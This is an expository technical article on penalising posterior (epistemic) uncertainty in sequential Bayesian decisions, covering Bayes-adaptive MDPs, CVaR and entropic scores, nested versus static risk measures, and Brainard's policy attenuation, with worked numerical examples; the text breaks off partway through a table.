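# Penalising posterior uncertainty in sequential Bayesian decisions

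## Beliefs, learning and the risk-neutral Bayesian policy

Penalising posterior uncertainty means subtracting from an action's expected value an amount that grows with the decision-maker's uncertainty about that action. This matters most when an agent acts repeatedly in an environment it does not fully know, because its early actions also produce the data it learns from. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop. The shop can keep suggesting the product that looks most profitable so far, or try one it knows less about, which may earn less today but shows how customers respond. A penalty on uncertainty pushes the shop towards the familiar product.

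The benchmark for judging whether that push helps or hurts is the risk-neutral Bayesian policy. An agent following this policy has no penalty, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected total reward, allowing for what it will learn later. The policy is easy to confuse with two other rules that also use the data and have no penalty but need less computation.

### Updating a belief

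A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before any data. It also needs a model of how likely each observation would be for each possible value of the unknown. After an observation $y$, Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

$$p(\mu\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\mu)\,p(\mu)}{\int p(y\mid\mu')\,p(\mu')\,d\mu'}$$

The result is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next observation.

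The integral is often hard to compute. For some pairs of prior and model, which statisticians call conjugate, the posterior stays in the same family as the prior and the update reduces to arithmetic. Suppose an action has an unknown mean reward $\mu$ with prior $N(m_0, v_0)$, and each trial returns $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. After one trial the posterior is Gaussian again, with

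$$m_1 = m_0 + \frac{v_0}{v_0+\sigma^2}\,(y-m_0), \qquad v_1=\frac{v_0\,\sigma^2}{v_0+\sigma^2}.$$

This is the one-dimensional case of the regression formula in Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. The mean moves part of the way towards the observation, and moves further the less sure the agent was before the trial. After $n$ trials, $1/v_n = 1/v_0 + n/\sigma^2$, so each trial adds $1/\sigma^2$ to the inverse of the variance.

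Take $m_0=0.2$ and $v_0=\sigma^2=1$. If the first trial returns 1.0, the mean rises to 0.6 and the variance falls to 1/2. If the second returns 0, the mean drops to 0.4, and the variance still falls, to 1/3. In this model the variance depends only on the number of trials, so the agent can work out in advance how sure it will be.

That is special to the Gaussian case with known noise. An agent who thinks an action succeeds about 90% of the time, with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the success rate, becomes less sure after a failure, and the variance rises from 0.008 to 0.012. In general, the agent expects its posterior variance to fall or stay the same when it averages over the results it might see.

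### Epistemic uncertainty and outcome noise

The agent's next reward is uncertain for two reasons. It does not know $\mu$, and even if it did, the trial would add noise. In the Gaussian model the two variances add up:

| Trials so far | Posterior variance of $\mu$ | Outcome noise | Variance of next reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

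The second column is epistemic uncertainty. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes it as uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced with more data. The third column is outcome noise, which many papers call aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who refuses to play a roulette wheel with known odds dislikes outcome noise. A penalty on posterior uncertainty applies only to epistemic uncertainty, the second column.

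Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, so a model that includes that state would treat the same uncertainty as ignorance.

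Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the more serious complaint that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities and then draw conclusions that hold for only some of them. They prefer to start from a decision and its loss function. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent expects when it takes the best action under its current beliefs, and the reducible part is the amount of that loss it expects more data to remove. The old distinction still holds in the Gaussian model. If the task is to predict the next reward under squared-error loss, the expected loss is $v_n+\sigma^2$, and unlimited data would remove exactly the epistemic part, $v_n$.

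### Three decision rules

In control theory, a certainty equivalent policy plans as if a single best guess about the environment were true. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) notes that such policies are optimal when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and the guess is the conditional mean, but not in general. The linear-quadratic case is easier because the agent's actions there don't affect how precisely it will know the state later.

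Outside such cases, acting on the guess ignores how uncertain it was. Suppose a coin has landed heads in its only toss, and someone offers a bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 3 on tails. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 100%, so the bet looks worth 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 2/3, and the bet is worth $2/3 - 3\times 1/3 = -1/3$. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes more generally that an agent that acts on a point estimate is prone to earning less than it predicted.

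**Posterior-mean planning.** The agent averages over the whole posterior, which fixes the mistake about the bet, but it plans as if that posterior will never change, even though it can update its beliefs and replan after each real observation. Ma and Lee describe this as solving the "mean MDP" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting step by step in a changing state).

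For the same coin, posterior-mean planning puts the chance of two heads in the next two tosses at $2/3\times2/3=4/9$, which ignores what the agent would learn from the first toss. The correct figure under the agent's own beliefs is $2/3\times3/4=1/2$, because a head on the first toss would raise the chance of another to 3/4.

**The risk-neutral Bayesian policy.** The remedy is to treat the belief as part of the state. Write $s$ for the physical state, $b$ for the current posterior over environments and $p_b(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$, averaged over $b$. With known rewards $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the best achievable value satisfies

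$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big\},$$

where $b'$ is the posterior that Bayes' rule produces from $b$ once the agent has seen $s'$. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. If rewards are unknown too, $r$ becomes the expected reward under $b$, and the rewards the agent observes enter the update as well. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, the belief update is deterministic given the observation, so the result is an ordinary MDP on a larger state space. Its usual name is a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

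Posterior-mean planning solves the same equation with $b$ in place of $b'$ on the right-hand side. Only the version with $b'$ includes the value of learning, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the two "different decision problems" in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*.

Getting this right takes a lot of computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable combinations of state and belief after $t$ steps in an environment with $|S|$ states, which is nearly ten million for five states and ten steps. In practice people approximate, often with posterior-mean planning. A well-known exception is the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among independent actions with unknown rewards. Gittins proved in 1979 that, with discounting, the optimal policy is to compute an index for each action separately and pick the action with the highest index.

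"Optimal" here means optimal under the agent's own prior. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that Bayes-optimality does not depend on how well the agent's beliefs match reality. An agent with a bad prior can therefore do badly even if it follows the Bellman equation exactly.

### When uncertainty matters to a risk-neutral agent

Suppose first that the agent makes only one decision, and that the reward from action $a$ is linear in the unknown $\mu$, equal to $c_a+k_a\mu$. Its expected value is $c_a+k_a m$, where $m$ is the posterior mean of $\mu$. This does not depend on the posterior variance, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between an action whose mean reward has posterior $N(0.2,\,0.01)$ and one whose mean reward has posterior $N(0.2,\,100)$.

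Now let there be a second period. Suppose a new action has an expected mean reward of $-0.2$ with standard deviation 1, a safe alternative pays 0, and one trial reveals $\mu$. With one period left the agent should leave the new action alone. With two, it can try it, keep it if $\mu$ turns out positive and go back to the safe action otherwise, so the second period is worth the expected value of $\max(\mu,0)$. For a Gaussian belief with mean $m$ and variance $v$ this is

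$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)] = m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt v}\right)+\sqrt v\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt v}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Here it comes to 0.307. The trial costs 0.2 and the plan as a whole is worth 0.107, so the agent should try an action that it expects to be worse than the alternative.

If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the expected gain per later period falls to about 0.0008, and the trial is worthwhile only if more than 235 periods follow. Uncertainty makes the action worth trying because the agent can stop after one period if $\mu$ is bad and continue for as long as it likes if $\mu$ is good. A posterior-mean planner ignores this option and never tries the action, because it expects $-0.2$ in every period at either standard deviation.

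Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the same point with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed that gives a reliable reward of 21 per meal. Travelling to a nearby bush reduces its reward by 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food; otherwise it is empty. If a good bush gave 100 per meal (an illustrative figure), the average over the prior would be 10, and posterior-mean planning would keep the caterpillar on the weed for life. If the caterpillar is patient enough, the optimal policy is to check the bush, because it can return to the weed if the bush is empty. With heavy enough discounting, the optimal policy is also to stay on the weed, so the risk-neutral Bayesian agent explores only when it expects exploration to increase its total discounted reward.

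The value of information is the expected gain in later decisions from what an action reveals. Information that could not change any decision has no value, however surprising it is. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a one-step version, the value of perfect information, which assumes that a single trial reveals an action's true value. Trying the action that currently looks best helps if it turns out to be worse than the runner-up, and trying any other action helps if it turns out to be better than the current best.

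### A safe action and a new one

A small example shows how a penalty changes these calculations. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a new action has unknown mean reward $\mu\sim N(0.2,\,1)$. There are $T$ periods, and one trial of the new action reveals $\mu$ exactly. In the Gaussian update this corresponds to $\sigma^2=0$, so the trial reduces the posterior variance from 1 to 0. Real trials are noisier, but with this simplification all of the learning happens the first time the new action is used. This is close to what Gittins called a bandit process, where one control continues an uncertain process and the other freezes it and gives 0.

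Without a penalty, posterior-mean planning and the risk-neutral Bayesian policy both begin with the new action, since 0.2 is more than 0. Posterior-mean planning assigns the new action a value of 0.2 in every period, whereas the Bayesian policy assigns a value of 0.2 to the first period and 0.507 to each later one, which is $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)]$ for this prior. The difference of 0.307 per later period is the value of information. If $\mu$ is negative, which has a 42% chance, the agent takes one loss and goes back to the safe action.

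The same numbers can be expressed as regret, the reward lost compared with the policy that would be best if the true environment were known. Bayesian regret averages this loss over the prior, while frequentist regret measures it for one fixed environment. A Bayes-optimal policy can still have positive regret because, as *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out, a policy that has to learn cannot be expected to beat one that already knows the model. Here an agent that knew $\mu$ would earn 0.507 per period on average. Trying the new action at once has an expected regret of 0.307 in the first period and none afterwards, whereas always playing safe has an expected regret of 0.507 in every period. These averages hide cases where trying the new action is worse. If $\mu=-1.5$, it loses 1.5, while playing safe loses nothing.

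Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, describe a conflict between exploration and robustness. An agent can learn the most from the actions it knows least about, but its estimates for those actions are also the most likely to mislead it, especially early on, when data are scarce. The paper's method adjusts for uncertainty while planning with a fixed posterior. It therefore differs from the risk-neutral Bayesian policy both in making this adjustment and in ignoring future learning, and the two effects are worth separating.

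In the example, subtracting as little as a fifth of the posterior standard deviation would eliminate the new action's advantage in the first period. An agent that then chooses the safe action learns nothing about $\mu$, so its posterior variance for $\mu$ is still 1 when the second period begins. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a two-action problem in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, where a large enough penalty kept the agent on the familiar action however good the other one was. How a penalty affects the first choice depends on its size, on how many periods remain, and on whether the agent's plan accounts for one trial removing the penalty.

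## Ways to write a penalty on posterior uncertainty

A penalty turns the agent's belief about each action into a single score, which the agent can use to compare actions. Four formulas are common, and each has a simple closed form when the belief about an action's mean reward $\mu$ is Gaussian, $N(m,s^2)$.

### Four scores for a Gaussian belief

The simplest score subtracts a fixed number $k$ of posterior standard deviations from the mean, giving $m-ks$.

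The lower quantile is the value that $\mu$ falls at or below with probability $\alpha$. For a Gaussian belief, $\mu=m+sZ$ with $Z$ standard normal, so the score is $m+z_\alpha s$, where $z_\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. At $\alpha=5\%$, $z_\alpha=-1.645$, which gives the first score with $k=1.645$. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, $z_\alpha$ is positive and the penalty becomes a bonus. Song and colleagues move from caution to exploration by starting with a low quantile and raising it as data accumulate.

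CVaR averages $\mu$ over everything at or below that quantile. Since $t\varphi(t)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(t)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Z\le z_\alpha]=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{z_\alpha}t\,\varphi(t)\,dt=-\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

and the score is $m-s\,\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$.

The exponential, or entropic, score is $-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\mu}]$, where a larger $\lambda>0$ means more caution. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\mu}]=e^{-\lambda m+\lambda^2s^2/2}$, so the score is $m-\lambda s^2/2$.

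For the new action of the previous section, with $m=0.2$ and $s=1$, the scores are:

| Score | Formula | Setting | Value | Below the safe action's 0 when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean minus $k$ standard deviations | $m-ks$ | $k=1$ | −0.80 | $k>0.2$ |
| Lower quantile | $m+z_\alpha s$ | $\alpha=5\%$ | −1.45 | $\alpha<42\%$ |
| CVaR | $m-s\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ | $\alpha=5\%$ | −1.86 | $\alpha<90\%$ |
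| Entropic | $m-\lambda s^2/2$ | $\lambda=1$ | −0.30 | $\lambda>0.4$ |

The 42% is the chance that $\mu$ is negative. CVaR is much stricter at the same $\alpha$. Even an agent that averages over the worst 89% of possible values prefers the safe action.

The formulas also differ in how fast the penalty shrinks. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, the posterior standard deviation after $n$ trials is $\sigma/\sqrt{n+\sigma^2/v_0}$. The first three penalties are proportional to it, so they shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The entropic penalty is proportional to its square and shrinks as $1/n$. With $v_0=\sigma^2=1$ the penalties are:

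| Trials | Posterior variance | $k=1$ | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR | Entropic, $\lambda=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.645 | 2.063 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.822 | 1.031 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.206 | 0.005 |

A variance penalty can be harsher than a standard-deviation penalty. If the prior standard deviation were 10, the entropic penalty would start at 50 and the one-standard-deviation penalty at 10. The entropic penalty also depends on the units of reward. Switching from dollars to cents without changing $\lambda$ makes it a hundred times larger relative to the mean. The other three scores rescale with the rewards.

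Outside the Gaussian case, the scores can rank actions very differently. Suppose an action's mean reward is 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%. It can't be worse than a safe action with reward 0. But its posterior mean is 1 and its posterior standard deviation is 3, so with $k=1$ the first score is −2 and the agent rejects it. The other three scores don't rank it below the safe action.

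Rare disasters affect CVaR much more than the quantile. If 1% of the probability in the earlier $N(0.2,1)$ belief moves to a model in which the mean reward is −1,000, the 5% quantile barely changes, from −1.45 to −1.55. But the 5% CVaR falls to about −202, and the entropic score with $\lambda=1$ to about −995. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove more generally that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can move CVaR by any amount, but not the quantile. They note that some authors see this sensitivity as an advantage of CVaR, because it takes large losses into account. The quantile is the better choice if the 1% comes from a carelessly chosen tail in the prior, but if it is a real chance of ruin, an agent using the 5% quantile will almost ignore it.

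### Penalising models or penalising outcomes

The four scores above apply to $\mu$, the expected reward in each possible environment. Ordinary risk aversion applies the same formulas to the reward the agent receives, which has distribution $N(m,\,s^2+\sigma^2)$.

Two actions each have $m=0.2$. The first has a mean reward that the agent knows exactly, and each trial adds noise of variance 1. The second has no noise, but its mean reward is uncertain with variance 1. In both cases the next reward has distribution $N(0.2,1)$, so an agent that applies the 5% quantile to outcomes gives both a score of −1.45. An agent that applies it to $\mu$ gives the first action a score of 0.2, with no penalty, and the second −1.45. More data would improve only the second action's score, so an agent that is risk-averse over outcomes would keep scoring the first at −1.45.

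*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the risk measure to uncertainty about the model. In its bandit problem, the expected reward is a weighted sum of observed features, with unknown weights. The agent scores each action by the CVaR of that sum under the current posterior, so noise in individual rewards affects the score only by slowing learning. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, similarly distinguish their work from safe reinforcement learning, where researchers typically apply risk measures to the randomness of an environment whose probabilities they take as known.

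### Separate measures for models and outcomes

An agent can dislike both kinds of uncertainty, to different degrees. The composite form allows for this by using two measures. For each model $\theta$, an inner measure summarises the reward $X$ that the action would produce under that model. An outer measure then summarises how those numbers vary across the posterior $b$:

$$\text{score}(a)=\rho^{\text{out}}_{\theta\sim b}\Big(\rho^{\text{in}}_{X\sim P_{\theta,a}}(X)\Big).$$

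Qian and Wang (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed this for single decisions. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, extended it to sequential ones and showed that several older models are special cases:

| Outer measure (models) | Inner measure (outcomes) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
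| Mean | Mean | Risk-neutral Bayes |
| Lower quantile or CVaR | Mean | Penalty on posterior uncertainty only |
| Minimum | Mean | Worst case over the models |
| None, because the agent knows the model | Any risk measure | Ordinary risk aversion |

A composite measure generally differs from one measure applied to everything at once. Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The policymaker could pool all the candidate distributions and average the income of the poorest 5% of the mixture, or calculate that average under each candidate and then average the results over the worst half of the candidates. Han and colleagues prefer the second method because its figure for the poorest 5% allows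 for being wrong about the distribution.

In the Gaussian model with $s=\sigma=1$ and 5% CVaR in both layers, the composite score is $0.2-2.063\,(s+\sigma)=-3.93$, while one 5% CVaR over the pooled outcomes gives $0.2-2.063\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}=-2.72$. The composite is much more cautious because it adds standard deviations, whereas the pooled measure adds variances. With the entropic score, however, the composite and pooled scores are both $m-\lambda(s^2+\sigma^2)/2$ if both layers use the same $\lambda$. The agent then treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, and it needs a different $\lambda$ in each layer to treat them differently.

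A weighted sum of the two variances would also treat them separately. *SENTINEL* (2021), which uses composite risk in reinforcement learning, objects that variance doesn't scale in proportion to rewards, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

With a Gaussian posterior, the minimum in the worst-case row of the table is always $-\infty$, because every value of $\mu$ remains possible however much data the agent has. In practice people take the minimum over a limited set of models. If that set is the interval $m\pm2s$, the worst case is $m-2s$, which is the first score with $k=2$. Ma and colleagues object that worst-case rules ignore how plausible the models inside the set are. In their example, a share price rises on two days out of five. A 40% chance of a rise each day would produce that record with probability 0.35 and a 60% chance with probability 0.23, but a worst-case rule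 over the range from 30% to 60% ignores this difference.

Economists have a closely related formula. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji score an action by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_{\theta,a}}[u(X)]\big)\Big].$$

"Ambiguity" here means uncertainty about which probabilities apply. The utility function $u$ expresses the agent's attitude to outcome noise, and the increasing function $h$ expresses its attitude to not knowing the model. A linear $h$ gives ordinary expected utility, while a concave $h$ means the agent dislikes spread across models. Applying $h^{-1}$ converts the result back to the units of $u$.

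Take $u(x)=x$ and $h(x)=-e^{-\lambda x}$. The converted score is $-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\mu}]$, which is the entropic score. For any other smooth $h$, a Taylor expansion gives a penalty of about

$$-\frac{h''(m)}{h'(m)}\cdot\frac{s^2}{2}$$

when $s$ is small. So every smooth ambiguity penalty eventually shrinks as $1/n$. The quantile and CVaR penalties shrink more slowly because they pick out a fixed fraction of the posterior, and the distance from the mean to that fraction is proportional to $s$.

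The smooth model meets the usual definition of a risk measure, including the one in Shapiro and Li, only in the linear and exponential cases. That definition requires that adding 1 to every reward adds 1 to the score. A logarithmic $h$, for example, breaks this requirement because the penalty gets smaller as the agent's expected reward rises.

### Nested and static measures

With several decisions, the agent must also choose when to apply the penalty. A static measure applies it once, to the total reward. A nested measure applies it at every step, to the reward from that step plus the score of all later steps.

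The main argument for nesting is time consistency. A plan is time consistent if it is the best plan at the start and is still the best when the agent reconsiders it later with new information. A two-step example shows how a static measure can lead to a plan that is not time consistent. There are four equally likely models, and the agent uses CVaR with $\alpha=1/2$, so it averages over the worst half of them. The agent has no choice in step one, and in step two it picks either the new action or the safe one.

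| Model | Step one | New action in step two | Safe action in step two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10 | 3 | 0 |
| B | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At the start, the worst half consists of A and B whatever the agent plans, because nothing in step two makes up for a loss of 10. The static score is therefore the average total over A and B. If the agent plans to take the new action after a loss, the totals are −7 and −11 and the score is −9. If it plans to play safe, the score is −10, so the better plan is to take the new action.

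Now the agent loses 10. Its posterior gives models A and B probability 1/2 each, and the worst half of this posterior is B alone. If the agent applies the same CVaR again, the new action scores −1 and the safe action 0. So it takes the safe action and abandons its plan, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

A nested measure avoids this. The agent works backwards and finds that the safe action is best in step two after either first reward, so it plans to take that action and then does. The drawback of this consistency is that the agent never takes the new action, which is worth 1 on average after either reward.

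The static agent could also have kept to its plan by switching from CVaR to the plain mean after losing 10. Shapiro and Li stress that time consistency depends on which measure the agent uses when it reconsiders, and they show how to construct later measures that make a given plan consistent. But the agent usually can't stay consistent if it keeps one fixed rule. Among the measures they call coherent, which include CVaR, only the mean and the worst case split exactly into a chain of measures of the same type. According to Han and colleagues, Bäuerle and Ott found another solution in 2011, adding information to the state so that static CVaR becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The entropic score isn't coherent, but it does split exactly if the agent applies it to total reward without discounting. However, it then penalises outcome noise as well.

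Nested measures are convenient because they lead to Bellman equations, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that the resulting number is hard to interpret. Suppose a plan has four steps whose unknown mean rewards have independent $N(0.2,1)$ beliefs. Their sum has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 2, so its static 5% quantile is −2.49. The nested version adds up the four separate 5% quantiles and gives −5.78. The sum has only about a 0.05% chance of being that low, so someone who chose 5% as a moderate level would be planning for a much rarer case than they intended.

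### The Bayesian risk Markov decision process

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) combines a nested measure with Bayesian learning. In its model, a random event $\xi_t$ occurs at each step. In an inventory problem, the state is the stock, the action is the order and $\xi_t$ is customer demand. The agent knows the function $s'=g(s,a,\xi)$ that determines the next state, but not the parameter $\theta$ of the event's distribution $f(\xi;\theta)$, such as the average demand.

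They write the problem in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, the value of being in state $s$ with posterior $b$ is

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\;\rho_{\theta\sim b}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim f(\cdot;\theta)}\big[r_t(s,a,\xi)+V_{t+1}(s',b')\big]\Big),\qquad b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)f(\xi;\theta).$$

To score an action, the agent first computes, for each candidate $\theta$, the expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state if $\theta$ were true. It computes the next state's value with the posterior it would hold after seeing the event that led there. It then applies $\rho$, for example CVaR, to these expectations under its current posterior. The agent works backwards from the last step. If $\rho$ is the mean, this is the Bellman equation of the risk-neutral Bayesian policy.

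One of their test problems involves a gambler who wins 2 or loses 1 for each unit staked, with an unknown chance $\theta$ of winning. A two-round version with stakes of 0 or 1 is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability, so a bet is worth −0.1 or 0.8 on average, and let $\rho$ be the average over the worst half of the posterior.

The calculation starts with round two. After a loss in round one, the probability of $\theta=0.3$ is 64%, so the worst half of the posterior contains only that value. A bet scores −0.1 and the gambler declines it. After a win in round one, the probability of $\theta=0.3$ falls to 1/3, so the worst half also includes some probability of the better model. A bet then scores 0.2 and the gambler takes it.

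In round one, staying out leaves only the chance of that later bet. That chance is worth $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ if $\theta=0.3$ and $0.6\times0.2=0.12$ if $\theta=0.6$, so staying out scores 0.06. Betting at once scores $-0.1+0.06=-0.04$, its value in the worse model. The gambler should therefore sit out the first round and bet in the second only after a win. A risk-neutral Bayesian would bet in both rounds whatever happened.

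The gambler sees the result of round one without betting on it, because the formulation assumes that the distribution of $\xi_t$ doesn't depend on the action and that the agent always observes $\xi_t$. An agent that is cautious in early rounds gives up the rewards of those rounds but no information, so it faces no trade-off between caution and exploration. That trade-off appears when the data depend on the action, as in the model of Song and colleagues, where the agent learns about a state and action only by trying that action in that state.

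Lin, Ren and Zhou derive an inequality implying that a plan never scores higher under nested CVaR than under static CVaR. Their derivation averages the second step over the updated posterior, even though static CVaR is supposed to judge both steps under the same $\theta$. If one $\theta$ governs both rounds, the inequality can fail, as it does for the gambler's plan. The plan's nested score is 0.06, but its static score is $0.3\times(-0.1)=-0.03$, because in the worst half of the models a win in round one is misleading and the bet that follows loses money on average. Nesting is still often the more pessimistic choice, as in the four-step example.

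### Keeping the posterior in the state

Lin, Ren and Zhou took about 65 seconds to plan six rounds of betting exactly over states and posteriors together, compared with 0.7 seconds using a single maximum-likelihood estimate. For their six-period inventory problem, the times were 49 minutes and 2.6 seconds. Their proposed approximation cut both exact planning times by more than 90%.

Some later versions still keep the posterior in the state. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2023) extends the formulation to an infinite horizon. It shows that a stationary policy, which maps each pair of state and posterior to an action, is optimal, and approximates this policy with a limited set of posteriors. Ma and colleagues also let the action depend on the posterior and allow risk measures over both models and outcomes.

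Others plan as if the posterior were frozen. Wang and Zhou use only the physical state, so their equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\rho_{p\sim b_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big),$$

with the same posterior $b$ at every future step. New observations arrive from time to time from a source outside the agent's control, and the agent then updates $b$ and continues solving. Song and colleagues let the agent collect its own data. It updates the posterior at the start of each of a series of intervals of random length, solves the frozen problem again and follows the result until the next interval. Han and colleagues similarly alternate between updating and planning.

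| Version | Measure over models | Measure over outcomes | Posterior during planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin, Ren and Zhou | CVaR, or another risk measure | Mean | In the state |
| Lin and Zhou | A class of convex measures, including CVaR | Mean | In the state |
| Ma and colleagues | General | General | In the state |
| Wang and Zhou | Lower quantile or CVaR | Mean | Frozen |
| Song and colleagues | Quantile | Mean | Frozen |
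| Han and colleagues | Coherent measures | Coherent measures | Frozen |

The frozen versions add a penalty to posterior-mean planning, which already leaves out the value of information, so they leave it out too. They also hold the current penalty fixed at every future step.

Freezing the posterior also weakens the case for nesting. Wang and Zhou list time consistency as a benefit of the nested form, but in their version it holds only until the posterior changes. If the gambler planned with a frozen posterior, a bet would score −0.1 in both rounds, so it would plan never to bet. After a win in round one, it would update the posterior, find that a bet now scores 0.2, and place it. The full formulation leads to the same behaviour, because the gambler sees the result of round one without betting. But the frozen planner has to abandon its plan to bet in round two, and if it had to bet to see the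 result, it would never have seen the win.

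## How the penalty shrinks early bets and interventions

Most of the examples so far offered a choice between a new action and a safe one. Many decisions are instead about how much to do, such as how far to raise an interest rate or how much of one's savings to put into shares. In these decisions, a penalty on posterior uncertainty tends to shrink the first action rather than rule it out. In some of them, even a risk-neutral Bayesian starts small, and the penalty adds to that caution.

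### Brainard's attenuation result

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how a policymaker should act without knowing how strongly the economy responds to policy. In the simplest version, an action of size $a$ produces the outcome

$$y=\beta a+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is outcome noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The policymaker wants $y$ to equal a target $y^*$, loses $(y-y^*)^2$, and believes that $\beta\sim N(b,s^2)$, independently of the noise. The expected loss is

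$$(ba-y^*)^2+s^2a^2+\sigma^2.$$

The $s^2a^2$ term is there because a larger action magnifies any error about $\beta$. Setting the derivative $2b(ba-y^*)+2s^2a$ to zero gives

$$a=\frac{b\,y^*}{b^2+s^2}.$$

The noise variance doesn't appear in the answer. As *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) explains, a policymaker with quadratic loss who knows how a linear economy works should ignore uncertainty about future additive shocks. Uncertainty about $\beta$ is different because the size of the policymaker's intervention determines how much that uncertainty affects the outcome.

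When $b=1$, $y^*=10$ and $s=0.5$, the best action is $a=8$. A policymaker who was sure that $\beta=1$ would choose $a=10$. The smaller action misses the target by 2 on average, but it makes the outcome less variable.

The action 8 maximises the expected value of the reward $-(y-y^*)^2$, before any penalty is added. Because this reward is curved, the posterior variance matters even to an agent that only cares about expected reward. It made no difference in the one-decision example at the start, where the reward was linear in the unknown.

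Now add a penalty of $\lambda$ times $s^2a^2$, the posterior variance of the mean outcome $\beta a$. The best action becomes

$$a=\frac{b\,y^*}{b^2+(1+\lambda)s^2},$$

which is 6.67 for $\lambda=1$. The penalised policymaker acts exactly as an unpenalised one would with twice the posterior variance.

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, similarly suggested that central banks should calculate the change that would get policy right "and then do less" (quoted in Wieland, 1998, *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*). *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument over time and finds that the policymaker should adjust gradually after a shock.

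### A smaller action teaches less

Dividing the outcome by $a$ gives an estimate of $\beta$ with variance $\sigma^2/a^2$. Each action therefore adds $a^2/\sigma^2$ to the posterior precision:

$$\frac{1}{s_{t+1}^2}=\frac{1}{s_t^2}+\frac{a_t^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Halving an action cuts the information it provides by three quarters. The table follows the example over five periods, with the same target in each and $\sigma=5$. Each agent chooses the best action for the current period. The table holds the estimate $b$ at 1 to isolate the effect of the variance, although in reality $b$ would change.

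| Period | Variance, no penalty | Action, no penalty | Variance, $\lambda=1$ | Action, $\lambda=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 8.00 | 0.250 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 8.68 | 0.173 | 7.43 |
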